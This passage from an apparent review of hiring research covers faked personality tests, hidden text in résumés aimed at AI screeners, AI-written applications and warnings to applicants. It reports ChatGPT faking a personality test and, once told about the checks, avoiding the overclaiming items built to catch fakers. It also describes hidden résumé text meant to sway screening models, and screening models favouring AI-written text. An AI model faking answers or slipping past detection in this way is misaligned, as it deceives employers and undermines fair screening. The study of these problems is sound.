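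In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) used an impression management scale and an overclaiming questionnaire alongside a personality assessment to detect faking. They ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Both groups received a job description and instructions to look as good as possible for the job. In some conditions they were also coached, which according to Hogrefe meant being told that the test included ways to detect faking.

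Without coaching, ChatGPT raised its scores but did not consistently outperform people. Coaching barely changed anyone's impression management scores, but it sharply reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming, to about the level of the human fakers. A language model can usually tell invented terms from real ones and may only need to be told to look for the invented ones. An applicant can give that instruction in one sentence, so bogus items are likely to become much less useful where people can use a chatbot.

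Coaching therefore made ChatGPT no easier to detect than human fakers, but it could still be detected. Since both groups were faking, the comparison can't show how many honest applicants the same cutoffs would have flagged. A hundred runs of one model also vary much less than a hundred people. The results are probably out of date, because language models have improved a great deal since these experiments.

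Instead, Hogrefe suggests looking for signs that an applicant used a chatbot. Online tests can record when a person switches browser tabs and how long each answer takes. Copying text to and from a chatbot causes pauses, but an applicant who uses a chatbot on her phone doesn't switch tabs, and an AI agent that fills in the test may produce a different pattern. Hogrefe says these signs are not conclusive and the evidence for them is too limited to justify widespread use.

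### What an employer can correct in a résumé

If an applicant hides text in an application, the employer can delete it and have the screener score the rest. The new score is the one the applicant would have had without the hidden text, apart from the model's usual variation between runs. Ellingson and colleagues found that lie scales could not make this kind of correction.

Deleting hidden text is also fair to an applicant who included it by accident, since she loses nothing she meant to show. An applicant who hid a true skill loses credit for it, but she could have listed it in the visible text.

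Deducting points after deleting hidden text is a punishment. The deletion has already removed the unfair advantage, so a deduction makes the ranking more accurate only if people who hide text are worse at the job. Rosse and colleagues suspected that extreme distorters would also be dishonest in other ways, but said they had no data on it, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on résumés with hidden text. An automatic deduction would also punish applicants flagged by mistake. An employer may still reject someone for trying to deceive it, but that is a decision about conduct, and a person should make it after reading the flagged text. Zhang and colleagues designed their detectors to point to the exact passage, which makes this practical.

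A warning label can hurt an applicant's chances even when it doesn't change their score. In a 2010 experiment that Filipkowski describes, 160 people who work in personnel selection compared two hypothetical candidates with different lie scores, and judged the one with the higher score to be less sincere and less hirable. Recruiters who see "possible manipulation" next to a name will probably react similarly, so it makes sense to show them the label only after someone has confirmed it. Barach's tool keeps its warnings separate from its text cleaning, and produces a risk score that an employer can use to send the file to a person for review.

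With exaggeration in visible text, employers face the same problem as the psychologists. An employer could ask a language model to rate how inflated each résumé sounds and subtract that rating from the applicant's score, but this would be a new lie scale. It would penalize exceptional applicants and ordinary ones who took bad writing advice, because both sound inflated, and it would miss careful liars, who sound modest. A detector of AI-written text would be even worse, since it doesn't check whether the claims are true. Hogrefe advises caution with results that fit the job unusually well, but the best honest applicant's results will also fit unusually well.

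An employer can check an applicant's claims. This takes far more work than deducting points, but the employer only needs to check claims that affect the outcome. To find them, it can remove each major claim from a shortlisted résumé, score the résumé again, and see whether the applicant would still have made the list.

Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier examples writes that she ran an audit. She ranks 15th with that line and 60th without it, so it is worth calling her former employer. If she only helped with the audit, the hiring employer can change "ran" to "helped with" and score the résumé again. This removes exactly what the exaggeration added to her score, which no lie scale could ensure. Claims such as "strong communicator" can't be checked this way, and the hiring employer would do better to give them no weight until it has met the applicant.

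Checking can help modest applicants too. Rosse and colleagues recommended looking again at people with very low distortion scores, because their test results may make them seem worse than they are. A similar case in résumé screening is an applicant just below the cutoff who wrote that she helped with an audit when she had run it.

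## Judging applications written with AI

A bookkeeper who asks a chatbot to write her cover letter may send one that contains no false claims or hidden text. The letter is still weaker evidence about her than the same letter would have been in 2020, because she needed little knowledge or effort to produce it.

### Why a good letter used to mean something

Economists explain this with the theory of signaling, which Michael Spence set out in 1973 and researchers have mostly applied to education. A signal is something capable people can produce more easily than others, so an employer who sees it can infer that the person is probably capable.

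Suppose 100 bookkeepers apply for a job in accounts payable, and 50 of them know the work well. A letter that answers the advertisement point by point takes each of those 50 an hour. It takes the others three hours, because they first have to find out what the job involves. If everyone values an hour at $20, the letter costs $20 for a bookkeeper who knows the work and $60 for one who doesn't. If sending it improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $40, only those who know the work come out ahead, so only they write one. The employer can then identify them by their letters, even if it doesn't care how well a bookkeeper writes.

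A chatbot cuts the cost of a tailored letter to about a dollar for everyone. All 100 applicants send one, and the employer is back to a 50% chance of picking someone who knows the work. The letters no longer give anyone an advantage, but applicants keep sending them because an applicant who doesn't may look uninterested.

Cover letters have never perfectly separated applicants who can do the job from those who can't. If 50 of 100 applicants can do the job, and 40 of them write a good letter along with 10 of the others, then 80% of the good letters come from people who can do the job. If chatbots raise those numbers to 48 and 45, the share falls to 52%. The employer receives nearly twice as many good letters but learns little from them about who can do the job.

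### What happened on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests this argument using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off digital jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. It covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a button that wrote the proposal for workers with a paid membership. The researchers could see who had used the button, but employers couldn't.

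The researchers had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the posting and understood the task. Five of the questions concerned tailoring and counted double. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. Scores ran from 0 to 18. The researchers also measured the time between a worker's first click on a posting and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

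Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average price was $149. Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even among those by the same worker. Workers who spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers who favored tailored proposals therefore tended to favor workers who put in more effort and were more likely to do good work.

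By the spring of 2024, this was largely no longer true. The same improvement in a proposal was worth about $15, and better proposals no longer predicted five-star ratings. Proposals written with the button averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among those written with the button, proposals that workers spent more time on scored lower. A screener that rewards tailoring could therefore rank someone who submitted the generated draft unedited above someone who read the posting and rewrote the draft.

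The abstract of *Making Talk Cheap* states that employers were willing to pay for tailored applications before language models "but not after". The estimates don't fully support this, because employers were still willing to pay more than half of the $26 afterward. The amount they would pay per point of score fell more, by nearly two-thirds, because scores had become more spread out.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are forecasts for a market where proposals carry no information, but in 2024 proposals still carried some. Later work, including *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026),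 cites the 19% as an observed result.

Employers in the simulation were no worse off because, without proposals, workers competed harder on price and wages fell by about 5%. A company that advertises a fixed salary would get the weaker hires without paying lower wages.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a second study of the same site, found a milder outcome. Cover letters became less informative once workers had an AI writing tool, and employers gave more weight to past work on the platform. The study found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often jobs were filled. But its data cover only six months with the tool and could miss effects as small as those in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where wages fell by 5% and hiring by 1.5%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but applications per job more than doubled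 over the same period, which would also push prices down.

Neither result shows that employers found equally good people by looking at past work. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the information employers could see besides the proposal and price, such as a worker's reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on past work also shuts out beginners, who sent about a fifth of the applications after ChatGPT's release.

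### Can evaluators still tell who is an expert?

A field study can't easily show how an evaluator would have judged the same applicant's letter had it been written without AI. For *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) collected both unaided and AI-assisted pitches from the same people. In 2023 they recruited 343 people online, about half to write as job candidates and half as entrepreneurs seeking investment. Each candidate had worked in either data science or management consulting, but had to apply for a job in each field. After writing each pitch alone, the candidate could use ChatGPT to improve it.

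The evaluators were 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in the relevant field. Each read eight pitches, knowing which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated the probability that each writer had worked in that field. Half of the writers had worked in the field they wrote about.

ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike. On average, evaluators put the chance of expertise at 45% with or without it. But these shares, calculated from the study's combined counts for hiring and investing, show that ChatGPT made it slightly harder for them to tell who the experts were.

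| Evaluator's estimate | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned the right way | 43.6% | 41.3% |
| Undecided (40% to 60%) | 20.3% | 21.9% |
| Leaned the wrong way | 36.1% | 36.8% |

Cowgill and colleagues report a 4% to 9% loss of accuracy, which makes the loss sound larger than it looks in the table. The 4% is the rise in evaluators' uncertainty. The 9% is the rise in squared error on a logarithmic scale, where small errors count heavily, so it mostly reflects a drop in confident, correct answers. The plain average squared error rose only about 1%, from 0.304 to 0.308, which could easily be chance.

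Both averages are also worse than 0.25, the average squared error an evaluator would get by answering 50% every time. The evaluators did this badly even without ChatGPT because they were often confident and wrong. Short pitches from strangers were already weak evidence of experience, so ChatGPT could not make them much less informative.

The evaluators seemed to notice the loss. They were willing to pay about $39 for better evidence, such as a background check, when ChatGPT was in use, compared with $37 when it wasn't.

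### When AI help makes good candidates easier to find

Some people would do a job well but write badly, perhaps because they are working in a second language. If a screener or recruiter judges their prose, they may rank below weaker candidates who write better, and AI can remove that disadvantage. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which résumé-writing software improved the writing and increased hiring. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this work contradicts the signaling account of similar markets.

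The two findings may be compatible if they concern different qualities of an application. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, employers paid more for workers whose applications showed that they had engaged with the specific job. They paid no measurable premium for the general qualities in the score, which included clear English and a professional tone. An AI tool therefore removes little information that an employer could have used when it corrects a bookkeeper's grammar, but much more when it reads the advertisement and writes a letter showing an understanding of it.

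In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise and luck, plus a boost from AI that varies from person to person. Suppose experts' pitches average 6 points and other people's average 5. If AI adds half a point for experts and a full point for everyone else, the gap shrinks to half a point and experts become harder to spot. If the boosts are reversed, the gap grows to 1.5 points and experts become easier to spot.

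Over the whole experiment, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged those writers more accurately when ChatGPT was available. The researchers suggest that these experts could steer the chatbot better than someone who lacked both expertise and strong English, because they knew their field's English vocabulary even if their general English was weak.

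AI makes competition between applicants fairer when capable applicants can give it details that others can't. A bookkeeper who has closed the books every month for ten years can describe that work to a chatbot in detail that a beginner can't. That advantage disappears if the chatbot fills in plausible details for the beginner from the job advertisement, and current models are much better at this than the ChatGPT of 2023.

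### Do AI screeners prefer AI-written applications?

When a language model reads the application, the applicant's choice of chatbot may also matter. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. They had several models write a new summary for the top of each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then chose the better of two summaries of the same person, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job advertisement.

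The larger models usually chose their own summaries over the human ones. After adjusting for factors such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues report a bias of 67% to 82%. This is the gap between how often a model chose its own version and how often it chose the human one, so the models chose their own about 84% to 91% of the time. They often did so even when human judges preferred the human summary. The preference was usually weaker, but still present, when the models only polished the applicant's wording.

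This comparison can't show whether a model favors its own writing or AI writing in general. Direct comparisons between models suggest that the preference is partly for AI writing in general. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose summaries by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 over its own. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those of the other models, and Meta's Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference.

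Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held two versions of five people's résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the model doing the screening. The model picked four of the ten. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If those figures are relative increases, the AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places on average, compared with two in an even split. Elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a gap in percentage points, and if it does so here, they took 2.6 to 3.5.

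The simulation probably exaggerates what happens in a real pool, where applicants differ in more than their summaries. Pagan and colleagues ran a larger test that is closer to real screening and uses newer models. They used 50 real résumés for each of ten jobs, half closely matching the advertisement and half matching it moderately. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every résumé, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10.

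When the screeners saw only the letter, the choice of writing model moved the score by up to about half a point on average. When they also saw the résumé, the most favored writing models gained only 0.12 points. The candidate's strength mattered far more, with strong and moderate candidates differing by 2.25 points on their résumés alone. Models still scored their own letters higher, by amounts ranging from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

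Small differences can still decide close cases. In the worst pairing, where stronger candidates used a disfavored model and weaker ones a favored model, about 1.8 of 25 stronger candidates lost their advantage because of the letter. Real applicants use a mixture of tools, so the usual loss should be smaller. It would fall mostly on people without a paid subscription, since the two small models that run free on a laptop ranked lowest with nearly every screener.

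Pagan and colleagues compared AI-written letters only with each other, so their results neither confirm nor refute the large preference for AI over human summaries. The results do cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' suspicion that this preference arises because models recognize their own writing. Measurable features such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement explained most of the favoritism, and Pagan and colleagues found little sign that hidden traces of a model's writing added to it.

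### Fixes that may only add noise

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced it from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3. Adding two much smaller models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3.

The vote looks like the better remedy, but replacing the two small models with coin flips would reduce the bias nearly as much. If GPT-4o chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the other two votes are random, the majority chooses GPT-4o's summary about 70% of the time, and the bias falls from 82% to 41%. The vote may therefore reduce bias because the small models judge more fairly, or only because they judge poorly. An employer should check that the panel can still tell a strong candidate from a weak one, using pairs of résumés with known differences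 like those of Castleman and colleagues.

The choice of screener may matter more than either remedy, provided the employer tests it on complete applications. Of the nine screeners Pagan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to which model wrote the letter when given only letters, and the least sensitive when also given the résumé. DeepSeek V3.2 became more sensitive when the résumé was added.

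### The two-ticket scheme

Another approach is for the employer to give every applicant the same AI help, as Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Two Tickets are Better than One*. They observed that running a technology-sector résumé through a strong model usually raised its score in an open-source screener, but running it through a second time changed little. So if the employer improves every résumé this way, applicants who already used a good tool gain little and the others catch up.

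The scheme works like this:

1. The applicant submits either her original résumé or a version improved by whatever AI she can use, whichever would score higher.
2. The employer has its own model improve the submitted résumé without adding facts.
3. The screener scores the submitted version and the employer's version.
4. The applicant passes if either score reaches the cutoff.

Each applicant therefore has two chances, or tickets. Suppose two equally good bookkeepers have original résumés that fall below the cutoff. One has a strong AI tool that lifts her résumé over it 60% of the time, and the other has a weak tool that does so 20% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. The employer's rewrite succeeds half the time for either of them. A bookkeeper now fails only if both versions fail. The first fails 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time and passes 80%. The second fails 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the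 time and passes 60%, so the gap halves to 20 points.

Cohen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the scheme never widens the gap between two people with the same original résumé, and never lowers the share of qualified applicants who pass. The main assumptions are these:

- AI changes only the style of a résumé and leaves facts such as skills and experience alone.
- Applicants with good and bad AI tools have equally good résumés to begin with.
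- The employer sets the cutoff so that no unqualified person passes, and the scheme doesn't change that cutoff. This holds if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use.

They also prove that if the employer repeats the process many times with a model at least as good as the applicants' best, the result no longer depends on which tool an applicant had. Their other proof requires an employer model no better than the applicants' best, so an employer can be sure of meeting both conditions only by using a model equal to that best one.

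The assumption least likely to hold is that employers use a cutoff. Many interview a fixed number of people, so each applicant who makes the list because of an AI rewrite pushes someone else off. The theorems don't cover that case, and the rewrite could help unqualified applicants too.

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers, and counted an applicant as qualified if their occupation matched the job. The employer and half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, while the other applicants had a weaker tool or none.

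| Job and the other group's AI tool | Qualified applicants who passed: usual method | Two tickets | Gap between groups: usual method | Two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager, none | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Project manager, GPT-4o mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Designer, none | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
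| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Designer, GPT-4o mini | 33% | 36% | 0 points | 1 point |

The scheme helped most where some applicants had no AI and barely helped where everyone had a decent AI tool. Free chatbots have improved since, so the difference in tools that it corrects for has probably shrunk for many applicants. Even with two tickets, the screener rejected most qualified people and at least 86% of qualified project managers. It scored résumés by how closely their wording resembled the job advertisement. Replacing the screener would probably have helped applicants more than the second ticket did.

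An employer that tries this should delete invisible text before the rewrite. Otherwise its own model may turn an applicant's hidden keywords into ordinary visible sentences that no detector would find. It should also compare the rewritten version with the submitted one for new facts, so that no applicant passes because of a qualification the employer's software made up. Cohen and colleagues told their models not to add facts and found none added in the samples they inspected, but they didn't check every résumé.

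None of these studies tested the two-ticket scheme with a screener that is itself a language model. The scheme might work better there, since rewriting every résumé with the screener's own model would give each applicant a version in the style that model favors.

### What an employer can do

If everyone obeyed a ban on AI, writing a good letter would again take effort and skill. Of the 100 bookkeepers in the earlier example, 40 who know the work and 10 who don't would write a good letter without AI. If half of the remaining 50 break the ban, there are 75 good letters, 45 of them (60%) from people who know the work. That is better than the 52% under free use, but a third of the good letters come from people who broke the rule, and honest people who write badly lose to them. Enforcement is hard, and software that tries to recognize AI-written text also flags the work of some honest writers.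 Even Cowgill and colleagues, who paid their participants, had to ask them whether they had used ChatGPT against instructions and drop those who admitted it. A ban makes most sense when writing is part of the job and the employer can watch the applicant write.

Allowing AI needs no enforcement, avoids putting honest applicants at a disadvantage, and lets weak writers present themselves properly. An employer that allows it can no longer treat a well-matched letter as a sign of interest or care, and should expect more applications. Average applications per job on Freelancer.com rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release. AI makes applications quicker to send, though it may not be the only cause of the increase.

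Requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI doesn't bring back the lost information. Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, and they still found experts harder to identify. Disclosure may also do harm if the screener sees it. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which labeling a text with a model's name shifted language models' preferences by up to 50%, whether or not the label was true. In that experiment, Claude favored text labeled as its own, and Gemini favored text falsely credited to Claude. An employer that wants to know how many applicants use AI can ask them, but should keep the answers out of the file it scores.

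Employers can equalize access through two tickets or by offering every applicant the same writing tool, and either would help people who can't afford a good one. Freelancer.com offered its button only to paying members, so only they got the advantage. Even equal access doesn't make the letters informative, though. In the signaling example, every bookkeeper has the same chatbot, and the employer still can't tell them apart.

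For most jobs, employers would probably do best to allow AI and ignore the prose in applications. They can drop the cover letter, remove the résumé summary, and have the screener score only facts such as past jobs, licenses and the software an applicant has used. The résumés in Xu and colleagues' experiment differed only in their summaries, so deleting the summary would remove the whole advantage the experiment measured. In Pagan and colleagues' test, showing the screener the résumé shrank most of the writing model's influence, and leaving out the letter would remove that influence.

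Judging applications by their facts rather than their writing also has drawbacks. Beginners have few facts to list, so an employer hiring for entry-level jobs needs other evidence, such as a short work sample. Applicants who can no longer gain by writing well also have more reason to exaggerate their facts. Asking for details that a former employer could confirm should limit the exaggeration.

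## Warning applicants

Besides detecting and correcting distortion after it happens, employers can try to prevent it. The cheapest way is to put a few sentences above the questionnaire warning applicants not to fake their answers. Psychologists have tested such warnings on personality tests for decades, and employers now show similar notices to applicants who might use AI.

### What employers tell applicants

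| Kind of warning | Typical message |
|---|---|
| Detection | Some of the questions reveal dishonest answers. |
| Consequences | We will drop anyone who answers dishonestly. |
| Verification | We will check your answers with your references. |
| Job fit | Honest answers will help you get a job that suits you. |
| Morality | Answering dishonestly is wrong and unfair to other applicants. |

*Thou Shalt not Lie!*, a paper on faking in job interviews, describes a 2003 review by Dwight and Donovan of 15 studies, 12 of them with real applicants or military recruits. Warning people only that a test could identify fakers hardly changed their scores. Warnings that mentioned consequences lowered scores slightly, whether or not they also mentioned detection.

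*I Warned You!* (Lammers, 2017) compared the usual threat, that the employer will catch fakers and remove them, with a positive message about the benefits of a well-suited job. The two messages reduced faking equally, and combining them worked slightly better than either alone. The threat seemed to work by making people less confident that they could fake without getting caught.

### How much faking a warning removes

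Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of faking warning types in preemployment personality tests*, pooled 34 studies and found that warnings reduced faking by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.39). They sorted the warnings by whether they targeted people's ability, opportunity or motivation to fake. Warnings that targeted all three reduced faking the most, by 0.36 standard deviations, but the interval was 0.25 to 0.47, so their advantage over the average warning may be small or nonexistent.

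The 0.31 reduction from a warning is about half of the 0.59 standard deviations that real applicants add to their conscientiousness scores, but a warning probably removes less than half of their faking. Moon and colleagues found that warnings worked least well in recruitment settings and with people who weren't university students, which describes most job applicants. Laboratory participants told to fake add 0.89 standard deviations, and 0.31 is about a third of that. If a warning also removes a third of what real applicants add, about 0.39 would remain.

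The results also varied so much between studies that Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some contexts. They advise employers not to rely on warnings alone.

### Two experiments with new warnings

*Applicant faking warnings* (Feeney, Goffin and Beshai, 2023) tested warnings on 534 online workers who thought an employer was considering them for a remote customer service job. Participants who wanted the job described themselves more favorably than those who didn't. The researchers then revealed that the job was fictitious and asked everyone to answer the same questions again as honestly as possible. The scores of those who had wanted the job fell, which shows that they had faked. They had faked by about the same amount whichever warning they had read.

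This design is unusually good because it measures each person's faking against their own honest answers. But the researchers split the participants among several messages, so only about 100 people saw each one, and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

*Assessing and Preventing Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, a dissertation by Feeney, reports a more encouraging experiment with Canadian Armed Forces recruits. The 466 trainees were already in the military and pretended to be applying to join it. One group read a warning that recruiters could identify fakers through references and checks built into the test, and would make them defend their answers. This group gave the most flattering possible answer about 8 times on average, compared with 14 in the group without a warning. Their average conscientiousness score was also lower, at 3.58 out of 5 compared with 3.77.

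A moral appeal asked the trainees to picture a deadly attack that a careless intelligence officer, who had faked their way into the post, failed to report. It had no effect, and neither did a warning that the recruiting officer would later compare the trainees' answers with their behavior in training.

The one successful result may not show that the warning made trainees more honest. According to the published description of the method, trainees who got no warning skipped the role-play and were asked to answer honestly. If so, the warned trainees scored below people who had no reason to fake, and the warning may have made them too modest instead. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each warning, 13 classes in all, so a few unusual classes could have produced the difference.

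### Why results differ

One likely reason is how much people want the job. *The Faking Dilemma*, a dissertation, tested 12 features of a hiring situation and found four with strong effects on intention to fake: how desirable the job was, how many other jobs were available, and whether the employer threatened to verify answers or to remove fakers. These factors also interacted. Someone facing eviction may be more willing to risk faking than someone with three other offers, who loses little by answering honestly. Students in a laboratory have no job at stake, so a warning may easily persuade them to answer honestly.

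The warning's credibility probably matters too. Recruits may believe that an army will call their references, but applicants for online customer service jobs may doubt that an unknown company will check whether they are really patient.

Some studies also measure only what people say they would do. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reviews interview research in which telling people that the employer would verify their answers with references hardly changed their intention to fake, but slightly increased their intention to emphasize strengths they really had.

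### The risk that only honest people listen

An average can't show who changed their answers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs, which go to the highest scorers. 400 answer honestly, 500 exaggerate mildly and raise their scores by 0.6 standard deviations, and 100 fake boldly and raise theirs by 1.5. If scores before faking follow a bell curve, the bold fakers get 22 of the 50 jobs.

Suppose a warning stops all the mild exaggerators but none of the bold fakers. Average faking falls by 0.30 standard deviations, almost exactly the effect that Moon and colleagues found, yet the bold fakers now get 30 of the jobs. The honest applicants go from about 5 jobs to 9. The employer does worse because the true conscientiousness of its hires falls from 1.8 to 1.6 standard deviations above the average applicant's.

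Real warnings may not work this way. In Dwight and Donovan's experiment with students, warnings reduced the share of likely fakers among the ten highest scorers. But the students had little at stake, and people who fake boldly for a real job may be harder to deter. Researchers who test warnings should therefore report who reaches the top of the list as well as the average score.

### Trust and fairness

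Applicants who never intended to fake also read the warning, and some may take it as an accusation. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reviews several studies that found warnings had no effect on how fair people thought the process was or whether they would accept an offer. Others found that threatening to invalidate dishonest answers made people more anxious, less willing to apply again and less likely to think the employer meant well.

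Wording seems to explain part of the disagreement. Lammers found that applicants reacted much better to the positive job-fit message than to the threat, and that they reacted less negatively to the threat when it included the positive message. In another experiment, telling people that honesty would qualify them for a $50 prize increased their motivation.

*Thou Shalt not Lie!* tested newer warnings for video interviews, including warnings that lie-detection algorithms would analyze the applicant's voice or body language. None reduced faking or the intention to fake, and some worsened applicants' reactions. An employer that bluffs about its technology may therefore lose applicants' goodwill without reducing faking.

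### Telling applicants that an AI will assess them

Some laws require employers to tell applicants when they use AI to assess them. These notices also change how people describe themselves, though they aren't meant to discourage anything. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants and finds that people who expect an AI assessor present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they believe AI values analytical people.

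In a field test on the freelancing site Upwork, the researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice, once with an AI assessor and once with a human. Freelancers rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 148 who expected AI averaged 4.41, and the 130 who expected a human averaged 4.02. The researchers couldn't assign freelancers at random. They also asked freelancers to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which may have encouraged them to adjust their answers.

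A controlled experiment gives a better measure. Participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human and 5.85 when they expected an AI. The AI group scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the human group. The average warning against faking lowers scores by 0.31 standard deviations, so a notice about AI on the same page might undo most of the warning's benefit, although the two figures concern different traits.

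The shift can change who gets a job. When 1,138 participants answered again at least four days later, some of them switched assessors. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer required a score above 6, 27% would qualify only under AI assessment. That figure includes people who would cross the cutoff between sessions even with the same assessor. The cutoff also matches the average score under AI assessment among people who switched (6.00), so a small shift moves many people across it. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns.

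Applicants may adjust their behavior even if they aren't told that an algorithm is assessing them. When Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests, most suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, though the company had never mentioned one. Those who suspected it more strongly tended to report adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

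Correcting people's beliefs about the AI had a larger effect. In one experiment, participants had to think of reasons they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at, and then described themselves much as people assessed by a human did. In another, the researchers told participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition. Those participants presented themselves as less analytical than people assessed by a human, apparently because they had formed a new guess about what the assessor wanted.

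In the *Harvard Business Review*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advise companies to be radically transparent about what their AI evaluates. This works well for facts. A bookkeeper who learns that the screener looks for experience with accounts payable can mention hers, and the employer can check it. Transparency works badly for personality traits, because applicants who learn that the employer wants analytical people can pretend to be analytical.

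Goergen and colleagues also tested a notice that AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision. The notice reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. An employer should use such wording only if a person makes the final decision.

### Warnings about hidden text and AI writing

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether warnings stop applicants from hiding text in résumés. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fear of getting caught explains the recent decline, but without such a trial their explanation is untested.

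An employer could test a warning by showing it to a random half of its applicants and counting the applications flagged for hidden text in each half. If 1% of applicants normally hide text, the employer would need about 4,700 applications in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. It should also inspect a sample of unflagged applications, in case the warning leads some applicants to hide text in ways the detector misses.

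The closest experiment on AI-written text used opinion pieces instead of job applications. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan the result. The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece. Some stopped using the chatbot, while others used it more. Overall, they copied about as much from it as the unwarned writers did, with a median overlap of 0.953 compared with 0.978, where 1 is a complete copy.

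When 251 judges compared pairs of texts and chose the one they thought a human wrote, they picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Tabach treats this as a real effect, but the nearly 2,000 judgments cover only 41 texts. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and without that person's two texts the figure falls to about 52%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Writers also faced no penalty for using AI. The experiment is too small to show whether a warning would make job applicants write for themselves or just hide their use of AI better.

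Public employers in Britain already use such warnings. The Civil Service forbids generative AI in tests and may withdraw an application if it suspects that someone has used it. The Scottish Government's *Recruitment* guide combines a job-fit message with a threat. It says that honesty helps determine whether an applicant suits the role, and that the government will withdraw applications that present AI-generated material as the applicant's own. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Using artificial intelligence (AI)* tells candidates not to use AI to invent or embellish their experience, and treats a breach as an integrity issue that may disqualify them.

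The Commission's rule against embellishment is the easiest to enforce fairly, because a former colleague can confirm whether a candidate did the work. A suspicion that someone used a chatbot is much weaker evidence than a colleague's account. A threat based on suspicion alone may frighten honest applicants whose prose sounds like AI.

### What an honest warning could promise

If an employer's software, before scoring an application, deletes everything a person can't see, the employer can truthfully tell applicants that hiding text won't help them. This removes the reason to hide text without accusing anyone. The employer shouldn't claim that it catches all hidden text, since nobody has measured how much the detectors miss. It also shouldn't threaten automatic rejection, because about one in seven of the rule-based detector's flags is wrong.

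A notice might read:

> We use software to help sort applications. It scores only the text a person can see on the page, so hidden text won't help you. If we find any, a recruiter will look at it and ask you about it before making a decision. Some templates add hidden text by accident. You can check by copying all the text from your résumé into a blank document, turning it black, and removing anything that shouldn't be there. You may use AI to help you write, but everything you tell us must be true. We will confirm your recent jobs and licenses before we make an offer.

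Each promise in the notice has to match what the employer does. An employer that never calls former employers should leave out the notice's last sentence, and one that can't ask every flagged applicant for an explanation shouldn't offer to. The notice doesn't mention AI detectors or lie scales because neither is reliable enough to support a threat.

Warning applicants about hidden text is useful even if only honest people follow the advice. If they cleaned up half of the files that the rule-based detector would otherwise flag wrongly, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 86% to about 93%.

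## Designing assessments that are harder to game

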